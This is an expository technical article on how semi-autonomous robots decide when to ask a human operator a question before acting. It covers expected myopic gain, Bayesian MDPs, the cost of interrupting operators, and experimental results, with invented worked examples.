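# Asking a human operator before acting: how semi-autonomous robots avoid acting on wrong models

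## What goes wrong when a robot trusts a wrong model, and what a question can do

A semi-autonomous robot acts by itself most of the time but relies on a human operator, who may be nearby or far away, for some decisions or knowledge. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, observed that many machines sold as autonomous are actually semi-autonomous. A robotic vacuum cleaner that gets stuck in a corner needs somebody to free it, and the Mars rover Curiosity stops and waits for engineers on Earth when its wheels meet too much resistance.

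Between contacts with its operator, the robot chooses its actions using a model, a description of what its actions lead to, what state it is in and what the operator values. A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action for every situation, and planning is the search for the policy that scores best in the model. If the model is wrong, the best-scoring policy can be harmful. One remedy is for the robot to find the doubtful part of its model and ask the operator a question about it, called a query, before it acts.

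A delivery robot has to cross a factory yard (the numbers in this example are invented). The forecourt route takes two minutes and passes a gate that pedestrians use. The back lane takes five minutes and is empty. The operator considers hitting a pedestrian as bad as 10,000 minutes of delay. In the robot's model, the chance of a collision on the forecourt is 1 in 100,000. This gives the forecourt an expected penalty of 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 minutes, against 5 for the lane, so the robot takes the forecourt. But the model's estimate comes from quiet mornings, and it is now four in the afternoon, a shift is ending, and the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The true expected penalty for the forecourt is 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. The robot calculated correctly but chose the worse route because its collision estimate was wrong.

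The operator, who knows about the shift, could have corrected this in a few seconds. Durfee, Karmol and colleagues use such a query, about how risky a movement is around pedestrians, as their example in *Selective Acquisition of Operator Knowledge for Safer Semi-Autonomous Robot Operations*, a two-page paper that probably goes back to 2009, although its publisher's catalogue dates it to 2024. The answer need not be precise. The forecourt is the better route as long as the chance of a collision stays below 3 in 10,000, so the operator only has to know whether the risk that afternoon is above or below that figure. If the operator had answered 1 in 50,000, the robot would still have chosen the forecourt, and the interruption would not have helped. To weigh the chance that an answer will change the robot's choice against the chance that it won't, Durfee and colleagues calculate the expected myopic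 gain. This is how much better the robot can expect to do with the answer to one query than without it, assuming that no more queries follow.

### Why planning harder does not help

The usual formal model for step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), write it as a tuple $M = \langle S, A, T, R \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the robot can be in, here its positions in the yard plus "has hit someone". $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ gives the reward for the state it reaches, here minus one for each minute and minus 10,000 for a collision. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

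A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its value from state $s$ is the sum of rewards the robot can expect if it follows $\pi$ from there on:

$$V^{\pi}_{M}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Every MDP has an optimal policy $\pi^*$, whose value is the highest possible from every state, and standard algorithms find it.

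Now let $M$ be the world as it is and $\hat{M}$ the robot's model of it. Planning gives the robot $\hat{\pi}$, the optimal policy for $\hat{M}$. The operator has to live with the value of that policy in $M$, and so loses

$$V^{\pi^*}_{M}(s) - V^{\hat{\pi}}_{M}(s)$$

which in the factory yard, without discounting, comes to 12 − 5 = 7 minutes. A faster processor or a better search algorithm brings the robot closer to $\hat{\pi}$. Neither does anything about the gap between $\hat{M}$ and $M$, because $M$ appears nowhere in the calculation.

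Looking further ahead with a learned model can make a planner perform worse. *HaM-World* (2026) tests this on four control tasks by varying only the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The normal setting was 6, and the best number was between 6 and 14 on every task. At 20 steps, performance fell by between 8.8% and 85.8% on three of the four tasks, although planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. This happened even though the planner starts afresh from a real observation at every step. Small prediction errors compound with each step it looks ahead, and the planner optimises its plan against the resulting inaccurate predictions.

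In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and *POMRL* (2022) restates and builds on their analysis. A discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to an effective planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. When the robot has estimated its model from little data, the horizon that minimises the loss is shorter than the one over which its performance is judged, and it lengthens as the robot gathers more data. So a robot with a poor model does better by planning less far ahead. That limits the damage from errors that build up over many steps, but it would not have helped in the yard, where the error is in the first decision. To correct that error, the robot needs a better number, which somebody already has.

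### Four ways a model can be wrong

The yard robot's model was wrong about what its action would lead to, which is an error in $T$. Errors in $R$ are different because they concern what the operator values. Suppose the robot's model has the collision risk exactly right but assigns no penalty to making pedestrians step aside, which the operator minds a good deal. Better cameras would not reveal this omission. Cohn and colleagues handle both kinds of error by giving the robot a probability distribution over many possible MDPs instead of a single MDP, and the operator's answer narrows that distribution.

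A robot can also be wrong about the state it is in, even when its knowledge of consequences and values is sound. Zilberstein gives two examples from a talk by Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's driverless car project. The car may ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road but not a policeman signalling traffic to stop, and at the time of the talk its sensing could not reliably handle either situation. A person can often understand such a scene at a glance, which is one of Zilberstein's main reasons for keeping an operator.

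*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates the expected costs of acting and asking in a case of this type, where a robot has failed at a task such as lifting an object and must work out why. It should squeeze harder if its grip was weak but change how it lifts if the object is heavy, so a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. The person it can ask is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. Under the paper's assumed costs, a robot whose own diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts at once. At 80% accuracy it should act, because asking raises the expected cost from 3.0 to 4.8. The two options break even at an accuracy of about 59%. Even a fallible operator is therefore worth consulting if the robot is unreliable enough and has some idea of how unreliable it is.

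The most awkward error is a missing variable. The yard robot's description of a state, for example, doesn't include the time of day. For a single trip, it does no harm to treat this as a wrong probability, since the operator says "1 in 1,000" and the robot takes the lane. But because the robot can't store the hour, it will apply that answer the next morning too, and go the long way round an empty forecourt. Worse, if the operator answers "1 in 50,000" on a quiet morning, the answer is correct then but will be dangerous to rely on by four o'clock. The method of Cohn and colleagues assumes that all the candidate MDPs share the same states and actions, so no reply can add a variable that the designer left out. Zilberstein's example is again the vacuum cleaner, whose plans don't account for the possibility that a person could carry it to another floor. Missing variables are one source of blind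 spots, which are kinds of situation in which a robot errs without registering any uncertainty, so nothing prompts it to ask.

### Asking, watching, steering and learning by trial

Remote control is the most direct way to make up for the limits of a robot's model, and people used it long before robots asked questions. The model hardly matters when a person makes the decisions, but remote control saves no labour. Tilbury and Ulsoy (2010), in *A New Breed of Robot Emerges*, reported that most unmanned ground vehicles of the time were remotely controlled and needed the dedicated attention of skilled operators. Demanding tasks could take several operators for one vehicle, and in combat the army might need another soldier to guard the operator, whose eyes were on a small screen.

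Alternatively, a person can watch the robot work and take control when it is about to make a mistake. Satyandra Gupta, an engineer at the University of Maryland, calls this the human-in-the-loop approach in *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015), an article for the website Robohub about small and medium-sized manufacturers. He contrasts it with "human-on-call", in which the robot asks for help. His students built a human-on-call robot that picks parts out of a mixed bin. If it is not sure it can pick the right part, it calls a distant operator, who helps with the hard portion, such as how a part is lying or where to grip it, and leaves the rest to the robot. One operator can then serve several robots. In the corresponding arrangement for driverless cars, called remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle advice or information but does not steer it.

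An operator who waits for the robot to call saves attention but may miss errors that someone watching could catch, because the robot calls only when it detects that it is uncertain. Gupta argues that robots should ask because a timely call costs far less than restarting a production line after a jam, but this argument holds only for failures that the robot can predict.

A robot could also learn by trial, without people. Each action then brings both a reward and some information, and many researchers have studied the trade-off between the two, known as exploration and exploitation. Cohn and colleagues took their basic calculation from that research and replaced the informative action with an informative question. In the yard, if the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a robot that learns from experience must expect about one collision for every thousand afternoon crossings, and it would learn very little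 from a few hundred crossings without incident. The operator can supply the same knowledge without anyone getting hurt.

Robots need to ask because operators may not tell them everything relevant at the start or speak up as the need arises. Cohn and colleagues argue that tired, distracted or busy operators cannot "reliably volunteer, unprompted" what the robot lacks. The operator also does not know what information is missing. An operator who knows about the four o'clock shift has no reason to mention it without knowing that the robot's figures come from the morning. The robot can work out which of its uncertain numbers would change its plan, but it does not have their correct values.

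In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a study with real users, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) review evidence that novices may understand too little of a robot's internal state to guide it well, and that even experts do not always choose the best moment to step in. They also warn that too many requests, or requests at bad moments, frustrate operators and lead to alert fatigue, while too few leave operators out of touch with what the robot is doing.

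### Where the idea comes from

Asking an operator before acting draws on two older lines of research, active learning and adjustable autonomy. In active learning, the learner chooses what to ask about. The field developed around the problem of training classifiers with few labelled examples, and the learner usually asks its questions before it is put to work, when nothing is at stake while it waits. Adjustable autonomy comes from robotics and concerns how much a machine should do alone and when it should turn to a person. Its researchers studied the demands on the operator early on. Zilberstein mentions two of their measures: neglect time, which is how long a robot's request can go unanswered before its performance drops below a set level, and bother cost, which reflects how often and for how long the robot asks for help.

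The work that joined the two for robots planning with an MDP came out of the University of Michigan. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge support from the university's Ground Robotics Reliability Center, which was sponsored by TARDEC, the US Army's vehicle research centre. The research was relevant to the center's work because unmanned ground vehicles failed often. Tilbury and Ulsoy, who both worked there, reported that most ran for about 20 hours or less between failures, and they listed adjustable autonomy among the center's projects.

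The two-page Michigan paper by Durfee and colleagues was most likely first presented in August 2009, though no record gives this date explicitly. Its publisher, the engineering society SAE International, dates it 15 November 2024 and assigns it to that year's symposium on ground vehicle systems, but this looks like the date SAE uploaded a batch of old papers. The paper's catalogue number is 2024-01-3080. Number 3079, Lee, Jin and Ulsoy's *Simulation Based Acceptance Testing for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2009), is dated 18 August 2009. Number 3087, *Fusion of Multiple Sensors for Safe Operations*, by Haley, Thornton and colleagues, has the same November 2024 date, but its entry lists the 2009 symposium as the event. Durfee and two of his three co-authors also co-wrote the 2010 paper, where they thank the third, David Karmol, for contributing ideas. If the 2009 date is right, the two-page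 paper is the first sketch of expected myopic gain, and the 2010 paper is its full statement.

Both papers tested the method only in simple simulated worlds. In a follow-up, Cohn, Durfee and Singh had the robot ask which action the operator would prefer in its current state or in one it might reach later. Michigan and the Army are still working on the problem. Tilbury co-leads the Automotive Research Center's *Enhancing UGV Navigation with Adaptive Human Intervention*, a project that began in 2024. It aims to let a ground vehicle predict that it is about to get stuck and ask a person for a way around.

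The designer of such a robot has to make several decisions, roughly in this order. The first is how useful an answer would be and how much effort it would take the operator to give. Next, the designer chooses which question the robot should ask and in what form, then when it should stop to ask and what evidence of doubt should make it do so. The designer also has to decide how far the robot should trust the reply and what it should do if none comes in time. The last decision is how to test whether all this has made the robot safer.

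## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

The value of an operator's answer depends on how likely it is to change the robot's plan and how much better the new plan would be. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961, and Ronald Howard in 1966, worked out the general theory of this quantity, called the value of information. Expected myopic gain (EMG) applies this theory to a robot that plans with a Markov decision process.

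### A plaza that may be crowded

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take a short route across a plaza or a long route around it. The short route is worth 10 to the operator if the plaza is quiet and −40 if it is crowded, because the robot may hurt someone. The long route is worth 4 either way. The operator can see the plaza through a camera and always answers correctly.

Suppose the robot puts the chance of a quiet plaza at 80%. The short route then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0, so a robot that doesn't ask takes the long route and gets 4. If it asks, it has an 80% chance of hearing that the plaza is quiet, in which case it switches to the short route and gets 10, a gain of 6. If it hears that the plaza is crowded, it takes the long route as it would have anyway and gains nothing. On average, the answer is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8.

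At a 95% chance of quiet, the short route has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−40) = 7.5, and the robot takes it unless it is told the route is crowded. The answer "quiet" now changes nothing. The answer "crowded" raises the value of the outcome from −40 to 4, an improvement of 44. The robot expects to hear "crowded" only one time in 20, so the expected value of the operator's answer is 0.05 × 44 = 2.2.

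Answering takes up the operator's time. If each question costs 3 in the same units, the robot should ask in the first case and not in the second:

| Chance that the plaza is quiet | Route without asking | Expected value without asking | Gain from a perfect answer | Gain less the cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | long | 4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 80% | long | 4 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 88% | either | 4 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
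| 95% | short | 7.5 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| 99% | short | 9.5 | 0.4 | −2.6 |

The gain from asking is largest at 88%, where the two routes are equally good. The robot is most uncertain about the plaza at 50%, but asking is only just worthwhile there, because the long route is so clearly the safer choice that even a favorable answer adds little on average.

At 95% confidence, the robot crosses the plaza without asking and accepts a 5% chance of harm. This is correct by its own figures, because over a hundred such trips it counts asking as a total loss of 300, and the roughly five bad crossings that asking would prevent as a loss of 220. If the operator finds those five crossings unacceptable, the harm penalty of 40 is too low, and the robot would ask if it were above 56. The operator could instead set a hard safety limit, which rules out certain outcomes no matter how much the robot would gain by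 risking them.

### Doubt about a whole model

In the plaza the robot was unsure of a single fact, but the model of a working robot contains a great many doubtful numbers. Cohn and colleagues cover them all with their distribution over possible MDPs, known as a Bayesian MDP. For transitions, the robot keeps a separate set of counts for every pair of a state and an action, with one count for each state that might come next. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one:

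$$\text{Dir}(p;\theta) = \frac{1}{B(\theta)} \prod_i p_i^{\,\theta_i - 1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that state $i$ comes next, $\theta_i$ is its count, and $B(\theta)$ is a constant that makes the total come to one. The robot's average estimate of $p_i$ is $\theta_i$ divided by the sum of the counts. The robots in the Michigan experiments started with every count at 1, which makes all lists of probabilities equally likely. To update, the robot only adds 1 to $\theta_i$ whenever it takes the action and sees state $i$ follow. As *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) points out, the counts then contain everything the robot has learned about its surroundings from experience.

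A robot that starts with counts of 1 quiet and 1 crowded for the plaza, then finds it quiet seven times and crowded once, has counts of 8 and 2, which give an average estimate of 80% that the plaza is quiet. Counts of 800 and 200 give the same estimate with far less uncertainty. A single probability can't express that difference, which matters when the robot decides whether to ask, because an answer is unlikely to shift an estimate based on about a thousand observations.

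The robot tracks rewards the same way, keeping a count in each state for each value the reward might take, such as 0, 1 or 2. In the experiments, the robot was unsure about either transitions or rewards and knew the other exactly.

An answer changes the counts more than an observation does. The robot asks for the transition probabilities of one action in one state, or for the rewards of one state, and replaces the old counts with the operator's reply. The robot accepts the reply even when the reply contradicts its own experience, because it aims to act well according to the operator's model of the world. It will therefore use a wrong answer in its plan. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, calls the assumption that people can answer such questions perfectly "somewhat unrealistic". The counts are also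 independent of each other, so a robot that learns one gate is dangerous at four o'clock learns nothing about the gate next to it unless the designer builds in a connection.

### The calculation step by step

Let $\mu$ stand for the robot's current beliefs, meaning all its counts, and $s$ for the state it is in. The robot first finds the policy with the best average value over all the MDPs it considers possible:

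$$\pi^*_{\mu} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu}\left[ V^{\pi}_{M}(s) \right]$$

This policy can be wrong for the most likely MDP. For example, with an 80% chance of quiet, the long route is best on average, even though the short route would probably turn out better.

Next the robot imagines putting a question $q$ and hearing an answer $o$. It updates its beliefs to $\mu_o$ and plans again, which gives a new best policy $\pi^*_{\mu_o}$. The gain from this answer is the difference between the new policy and the old one, with both valued under the updated beliefs:

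$$\text{Gain}(q,o) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu_o}\left[ V^{\pi^*_{\mu_o}}_{M}(s) \right] - \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu_o}\left[ V^{\pi^*_{\mu}}_{M}(s) \right]$$

The robot doesn't know which answer it will get, but its current beliefs imply a probability for each. Averaging over the answers gives the expected myopic gain:

$$\text{EMG}(q) = \sum_o P(o \mid \mu, q)\; \text{Gain}(q,o)$$

An integral replaces the sum when the answer can be any number in a range. The robot makes this calculation for every available question, subtracts each question's cost $C(q)$, and asks the one with the largest remainder if that remainder is positive. Otherwise it follows its existing plan.

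The value of asking depends heavily on the question. "Is the plaza quiet now?" is worth 4.8 at an 80% chance of quiet. "How often is the plaza quiet at this hour?", a transition question of the kind Cohn and colleagues studied, is worth only about 0.7 with counts of 8 and 2. It is worth less because the robot would change its route only if the operator named a figure above 88%, which the robot considers about 30% likely, and even then it might meet a crowd.

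Cohn and colleagues also considered and rejected a simpler definition of gain, the value the robot expects after the answer minus the value it expected before. At a 95% chance of quiet, the robot expects 7.5 before it asks. If it hears "crowded", it takes the long route and expects 4. Under the simpler definition, this is a loss of 3.5, even though the answer kept the robot out of a crowd. But the plaza was already crowded, so the 7.5 was never available. Valuing both routes under the updated beliefs gives a gain of 44, as before.

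The two definitions agree when averaged over all possible answers. In the plaza, the simpler one gives 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × (−3.5), which is again 2.2. Cohn explains that, before the robot asks, its possible future beliefs average out to its present ones, so the expected value of the old policy can change with a particular answer but not on average. The choice of definition therefore affects the value assigned to a particular answer, but not which question a robot with exact arithmetic would choose.

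The gain from an answer is never negative, because the robot chooses the best policy under its new beliefs and the old policy is still one of the options. If the answer doesn't change the policy, the gain is zero, however much the robot has learned.

This guarantee has conditions, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, set out in an appendix. The same actions must be open to the robot before and after the question, its beliefs must give the right probabilities for the answers, and it must choose afresh once it has heard one. Their own system, REVOIR, meets the last condition only roughly, because a language model proposes a handful of candidate actions after each answer and may miss the good ones. Suppose each of $K$ candidates has a probability of at most $\delta$ of falling more than $\varepsilon$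 short of the best possible action, and rewards span a range $D$. The expected shortfall is then at most

$$\varepsilon + (D - \varepsilon)\,\delta^{K}$$

With $D = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the bound is 0.53 for one candidate and 0.08 for five. A question is sure to help the system only if a perfect planner would gain more than the bound from the answer.

All of this holds when value is calculated from the robot's own beliefs, before subtracting the penalty for asking. If those beliefs are badly wrong, a true answer can still lead to a worse plan.

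Cohn and colleagues prove that EMG picks the best possible question, whatever the robot's beliefs and current state, under two conditions:

1. The robot can ask exactly one question, and has to ask it in its current state.
2. Once it has the answer, it settles on a policy and never changes it.

The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem's conditions exclude everything that the calculation leaves out. The theorem is mainly useful for showing where EMG might go wrong. EMG adds up rewards as far ahead as any planner does. Its only short-sighted assumption is that the robot will learn nothing more after this one answer.

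### Tests in a tree and a grid

Cohn and colleagues tested EMG in two simulated worlds small enough to try every question. In the "tree", the robot starts at the root, takes two actions with uncertain results, and ends in one of four final states. When the questions concern transitions, two of these states carry rewards, of 0.4 and 1.0. In the "grid", which has nine squares, the robot starts in one corner and heads for a reward of 1 in the opposite corner. Two of the squares on the way carry penalties of 10 and 2.

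The researchers drew 10,000 complete MDPs from the robot's initial beliefs and treated each in turn as the real world. The robot asked its question, received the answer that was true in that MDP, and planned again. The value of the question was the difference in value between the new policy and the old one in that MDP. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

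They compared EMG with three other ways to choose a question. One picked a question at random. "Best fixed" used hindsight to find the single question with the highest average value over the whole sample, and "omniscient" used hindsight to find the best question for each MDP separately. No real robot could use the last two, but they show how much EMG could be improved.

| World and type of question | Random | EMG | Best fixed | Omniscient |
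|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, transitions | 0.0137 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 | 0.0473 |
| Grid, transitions | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 3.12 |
| Tree, rewards | 0.0530 | 0.0576 | 0.0586 | 0.127 |
| Grid, rewards | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

For transitions in the grid, the question EMG chose was worth nearly twice as much as a random one and 97% as much as the best fixed question. It concerned an action in the central square, where a wrong step on the way to the goal does the most harm. Some of the remaining gap is luck, because the four actions in that square look identical to the robot beforehand and the best fixed question is whichever did best in the sample. Even so, Cohn grants that there is clear evidence of optimality in the tree but not in the grid.

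The omniscient figure of 3.12 is more than four times EMG's. To reach it, the robot would have to know which of its beliefs was wrong before asking, so falling short of it is not a fault in the method. The gap shows how much value the robot misses when it has to choose its one question without knowing this.

The experiment favored EMG because the researchers drew the test worlds from the robot's own initial beliefs, which made those beliefs correct by construction, and because the simulated operator never made a mistake. The results show that the calculation works when its inputs are sound, but not how well it would work in a factory yard where all the robot's figures date from the morning.

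### When the robot will learn more later

Real robots break both conditions of the theorem all the time. They go on learning as they work, and they can usually ask again.

To simulate later learning, Cohn and colleagues let the robot ask its own question, then gave it the answers to one or two more picked at random. EMG's choice of question still worked well. With one extra answer in the grid, its transition question led to a total value of 1.03, compared with 1.05 for best fixed and 0.739 for random. With two extra answers, EMG and best fixed tied at 1.35.

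EMG's estimate of the question's value was less reliable. For transitions in the tree, EMG predicted a gain of 0.0212, close to the actual gain of 0.0202 when the robot received no further information. When one extra answer was on the way, the robot's question added only 0.0164, and with two it added only 0.0121. If the penalty for asking had been 0.015, a robot about to receive two more answers would have interrupted its operator for a gain smaller than the penalty. The error can be much larger. If the plaza robot will see the whole plaza from the last corner before it has to commit, the operator's answer is worth nothing, but EMG would still estimate its value at 4.8.

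Being able to ask several questions causes the opposite error, because EMG doesn't count the value of a question that only helps when combined with another. Suppose the short route also passes through a gate, and is worth 10 if the plaza is quiet and the gate is open, and −40 otherwise. Each condition has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the other. If the robot learned only that the plaza was quiet, the short route's expected value would be 0, still below the long route's 4, so asking about the plaza alone can't change the plan and has an EMG of zero. The same is true of the gate. Yet both answers together are worth 0.64 × 6, or about 3.8. If each question costs 1, a robot that uses EMG would ask neither, while one that looked two questions ahead would ask about the plaza and then, if it was quiet, about the gate, for an average net gain of about 2.

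No such problem appeared in the test worlds. When the robot used EMG to choose two questions in a row, the pair was worth 1.17 for transitions in the grid, compared with 1.25 for the best fixed pair and 0.640 for a random pair. For rewards in the grid, EMG beat the best fixed pair, 2.31 to 2.13, because it could choose its second question after seeing the first answer. In longer sequences, each further question generally added less than the one before, so for any given penalty per question, the robot should eventually stop asking.

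A full solution would treat the robot's beliefs as part of its state and plan over both. This is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives the equation for the best achievable value when the rewards are known. With $\mu'$ for the beliefs after the robot has seen the next state $s'$, and $\bar{T}_\mu$ for the average transition probabilities under $\mu$, it reads

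$$V^*(s,\mu) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar{T}_\mu(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s',\mu') \Big\}$$

Because $\mu'$ appears on the right side of the equation, the value of every action includes the value of what the robot will learn from it. A question would be another action, one that changes only the robot's beliefs. EMG instead updates the beliefs once, for the answer, and then keeps them fixed. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* stresses that planning with fixed beliefs and planning with changing ones are different decision problems, so solving the first more precisely will not solve the second.

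### Waiting until the answer matters

The theorem also assumes that the robot asks before it moves, but waiting is often better. In the tree, the most valuable transition question at the start is about a state the robot has only a 50% chance of reaching. If the robot takes its first step and then asks about the state it has reached, the answer is certain to be relevant.

Cohn and colleagues turned this into a rule they call "Ask When Impacts Next Action". The robot works out its best question and the new plan that would follow each possible answer. It asks only if these plans begin with different actions. Otherwise, it takes the shared first action and repeats the check in its next state. Under this rule, the plaza robot would drive to the fork between its two routes before calling anyone.

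For transition questions in the grid, waiting raised the average value from 0.715 to 0.869 because the robot asked only once it knew which of the two bad squares it had strayed near. Tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to ask also helped, raising the value to 0.750. For reward questions, the waiting rule made no difference, with a value of 1.23 either way, and coin tosses lowered the value to 1.18, because knowing where the rewards are helps most before the robot sets out.

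The cost of asking can make EMG delay a question without any special rule. In the tree, a question about a later state is worth more once the robot has reached that state. If the cost lies between the question's value at the start and its value on arrival, EMG waits to ask until the robot arrives.

Cohn later pointed out a weakness in the waiting rule. The robot asks whenever one possible answer would change its next action, however improbable that answer is, so a robot facing many remote possibilities would interrupt its operator too often. Cohn suggested requiring a minimum gain as well. The rule also assumes that the operator replies immediately. In practice, a robot that waits until the fork to ask has to stand there until somebody answers, whereas one that asked on departure could have driven in the meantime.

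### What the calculation costs in computing time

To calculate the value of a question, the robot has to update its beliefs and make a new plan for every possible answer. It has to repeat this for every question it might ask, so the work grows with the number of questions times the number of answers. Making even one plan already takes a lot of computation.

A question whose answer is a probability has infinitely many possible answers, so Cohn and colleagues sampled them. They found that about 200 samples were enough for transition questions and 500 for reward questions. The nine-square grid has eight squares from which the robot can move, with four actions in each, so there are 32 possible transition questions. With 200 sampled answers for each, the robot makes about 6,400 plans to decide whether to ask one question.

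They also needed a shortcut for planning. The robot plans in the mean MDP, in which every uncertain number takes its average value, instead of searching for the policy that does best on average over all possible MDPs. This gives exactly the right policy when only the rewards are uncertain, or when the transitions are uncertain but the robot can never return to a state. Otherwise it is an approximation, because the same uncertain number can enter a plan more than once. With counts of 8 and 2, the average chance of finding the plaza quiet on two separate visits is 65.5%, but the mean MDP gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Cohn and colleagues report that the approximation was generally good in small tests.

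The shortcut is still in use fifteen years later. *EUBRL* (2025) describes full Bayesian planning as typically intractable, because there are too many combinations of states and beliefs to list and the beliefs must be recalculated in every new state. Its learner instead solves the mean MDP repeatedly as data come in. *VariBASed* (2026) tackles the full problem with a neural network that learns to represent the beliefs and a planner that simulates many possible futures. It aims to make such planning improve with more computing power. However, its learner gathers information by acting, and the method does not account for the demands that questions would place on an operator's attention.

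Robots that ask have reduced computation mostly by considering fewer answers or fewer questions. If a reward can only be 0, 1 or 2, the robot can replace sampling with a short sum and get an exact result. It can also limit itself to questions about nearby states, which EMG chooses most often, or about junctions and bottlenecks, where one choice decides much of what follows. If a few underlying quantities determine the whole model, the robot can ask about those. Cohn and colleagues mention encouraging early results of this kind in a world of 10,000 states, but give no figures.

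Another way to save time is to shortlist questions with a faster method. Cohn tried this in a simulated driving task, with questions about which action the operator would take. Measuring how uncertain the robot was about the right action took about 1/200 as long per question as EMG. With less than three seconds to choose, the robot found better questions using the uncertainty measure than using EMG, because it could evaluate more of them. With more time, EMG did better. A hybrid that ranked 16 questions by uncertainty, then ran EMG down the list until time ran out, matched or beat both at every time limit.

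The robot can shorten the list further. Cohn, Singh and Durfee proved in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (2014) that if a question can have only a fixed number of answers, the robot loses nothing by considering only questions that ask the operator to choose among that many decisions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh extended this result in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* to robots that are unsure of their operator's rewards, where the decisions are whole policies.

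Some guarantees exist for sequences of questions in simpler settings. In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and Karbasi (2014) group all the hypotheses for which the same decision is good enough, then choose tests to bring the remaining hypotheses within one such group as quickly as possible. They prove that their algorithm is competitive with the best possible sequence, which is intractable to compute, and demonstrate it on a robot arm that had to locate objects by touch.

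By 2023 robots could do this kind of calculation while they worked. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot has to move a cup to a place that only the person knows. The robot keeps a distribution over possible reward functions and estimates the value of several questions, each a choice between two options for the person to compare. It asks the best question only if its value exceeds a threshold.

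### Letting a language model estimate the value

The methods so far need a list of possible MDPs, or at least of possible reward functions, and nobody can write one down for a request like "make breakfast". Two systems from 2026 use a language model to supply the missing probabilities. Both ran in software with simulated users, but they follow the same rule as the plaza robot.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to give a probability for each thing the user might want. For each possible question, the model predicts how a user with each of these wishes would answer, then works out how each answer would change its probabilities. To keep the number of answers small, the system asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's value exceeds its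 penalty.

The researchers compared this with simpler rules, such as asking until the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and tuned those rules separately for each task and penalty per question. The calculation needed no tuning and matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game that mixed low and high stakes, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best tuned rule. It did worse at higher penalties, scoring 1.38 against 2.28 at 0.10, and −0.96 at 0.20, where never asking would have scored 0. An exact calculation would, on average, score at least as well as never asking, because it asks only when it expects a net benefit. The likely cause is therefore inaccuracy in the model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably well calibrated for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases, where the stakes in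 their game were ten times as high.

Unlike EMG, REVOIR accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake afterwards. When that is possible, acting also brings information, so a question is worth asking only if it is better than acting first and hearing the complaint. In a question-answering test with a small language model by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, REVOIR reached a correctness of 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. A variant designed only to reduce its uncertainty needed 6.9 to reach 0.58. For a robot, this reasoning applies to mistakes that somebody can undo, such as setting the wrong table, but not to a collision.

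In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a system that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. But it is as short-sighted as EMG because it values each question as though it had to act immediately after the answer, a limitation Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note.

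### Putting a price on the interruption

The cost of asking, $C(q)$, affects the robot's behaviour as much as the gain does, and is usually the less reliable estimate. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* assumed that a question cost as much as three retries, which meant the failing robot should act alone only if its own diagnoses were at least 59% accurate. If a question costs only one retry, that threshold rises to 82%. At six retries it falls to 24%, and at ten the robot should never ask.

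Durfee and colleagues paired EMG with a model of how much each reply burdens the operator. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, and describe this as a first approximation to mental effort, which nobody yet knows how to model well. A fixed penalty ignores that the tenth interruption in an hour is worse than the first. According to Cohn, the underlying difficulty is that the designer has to express the operator's annoyance in the same units as the robot's rewards.

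A robot can avoid calculating the value of every possible answer by learning from experience when help is useful. Jiang and colleagues treat asking for help as a partially observable MDP, in which the robot has to infer the parts of the state it can't see. These include how skilled the operator is and whether help would make any difference at the moment. Their method learns a policy that uses the robot's recent progress and the outcomes of earlier requests to predict whether help would be useful. The quality of the policy is limited by the experience it is learned from.

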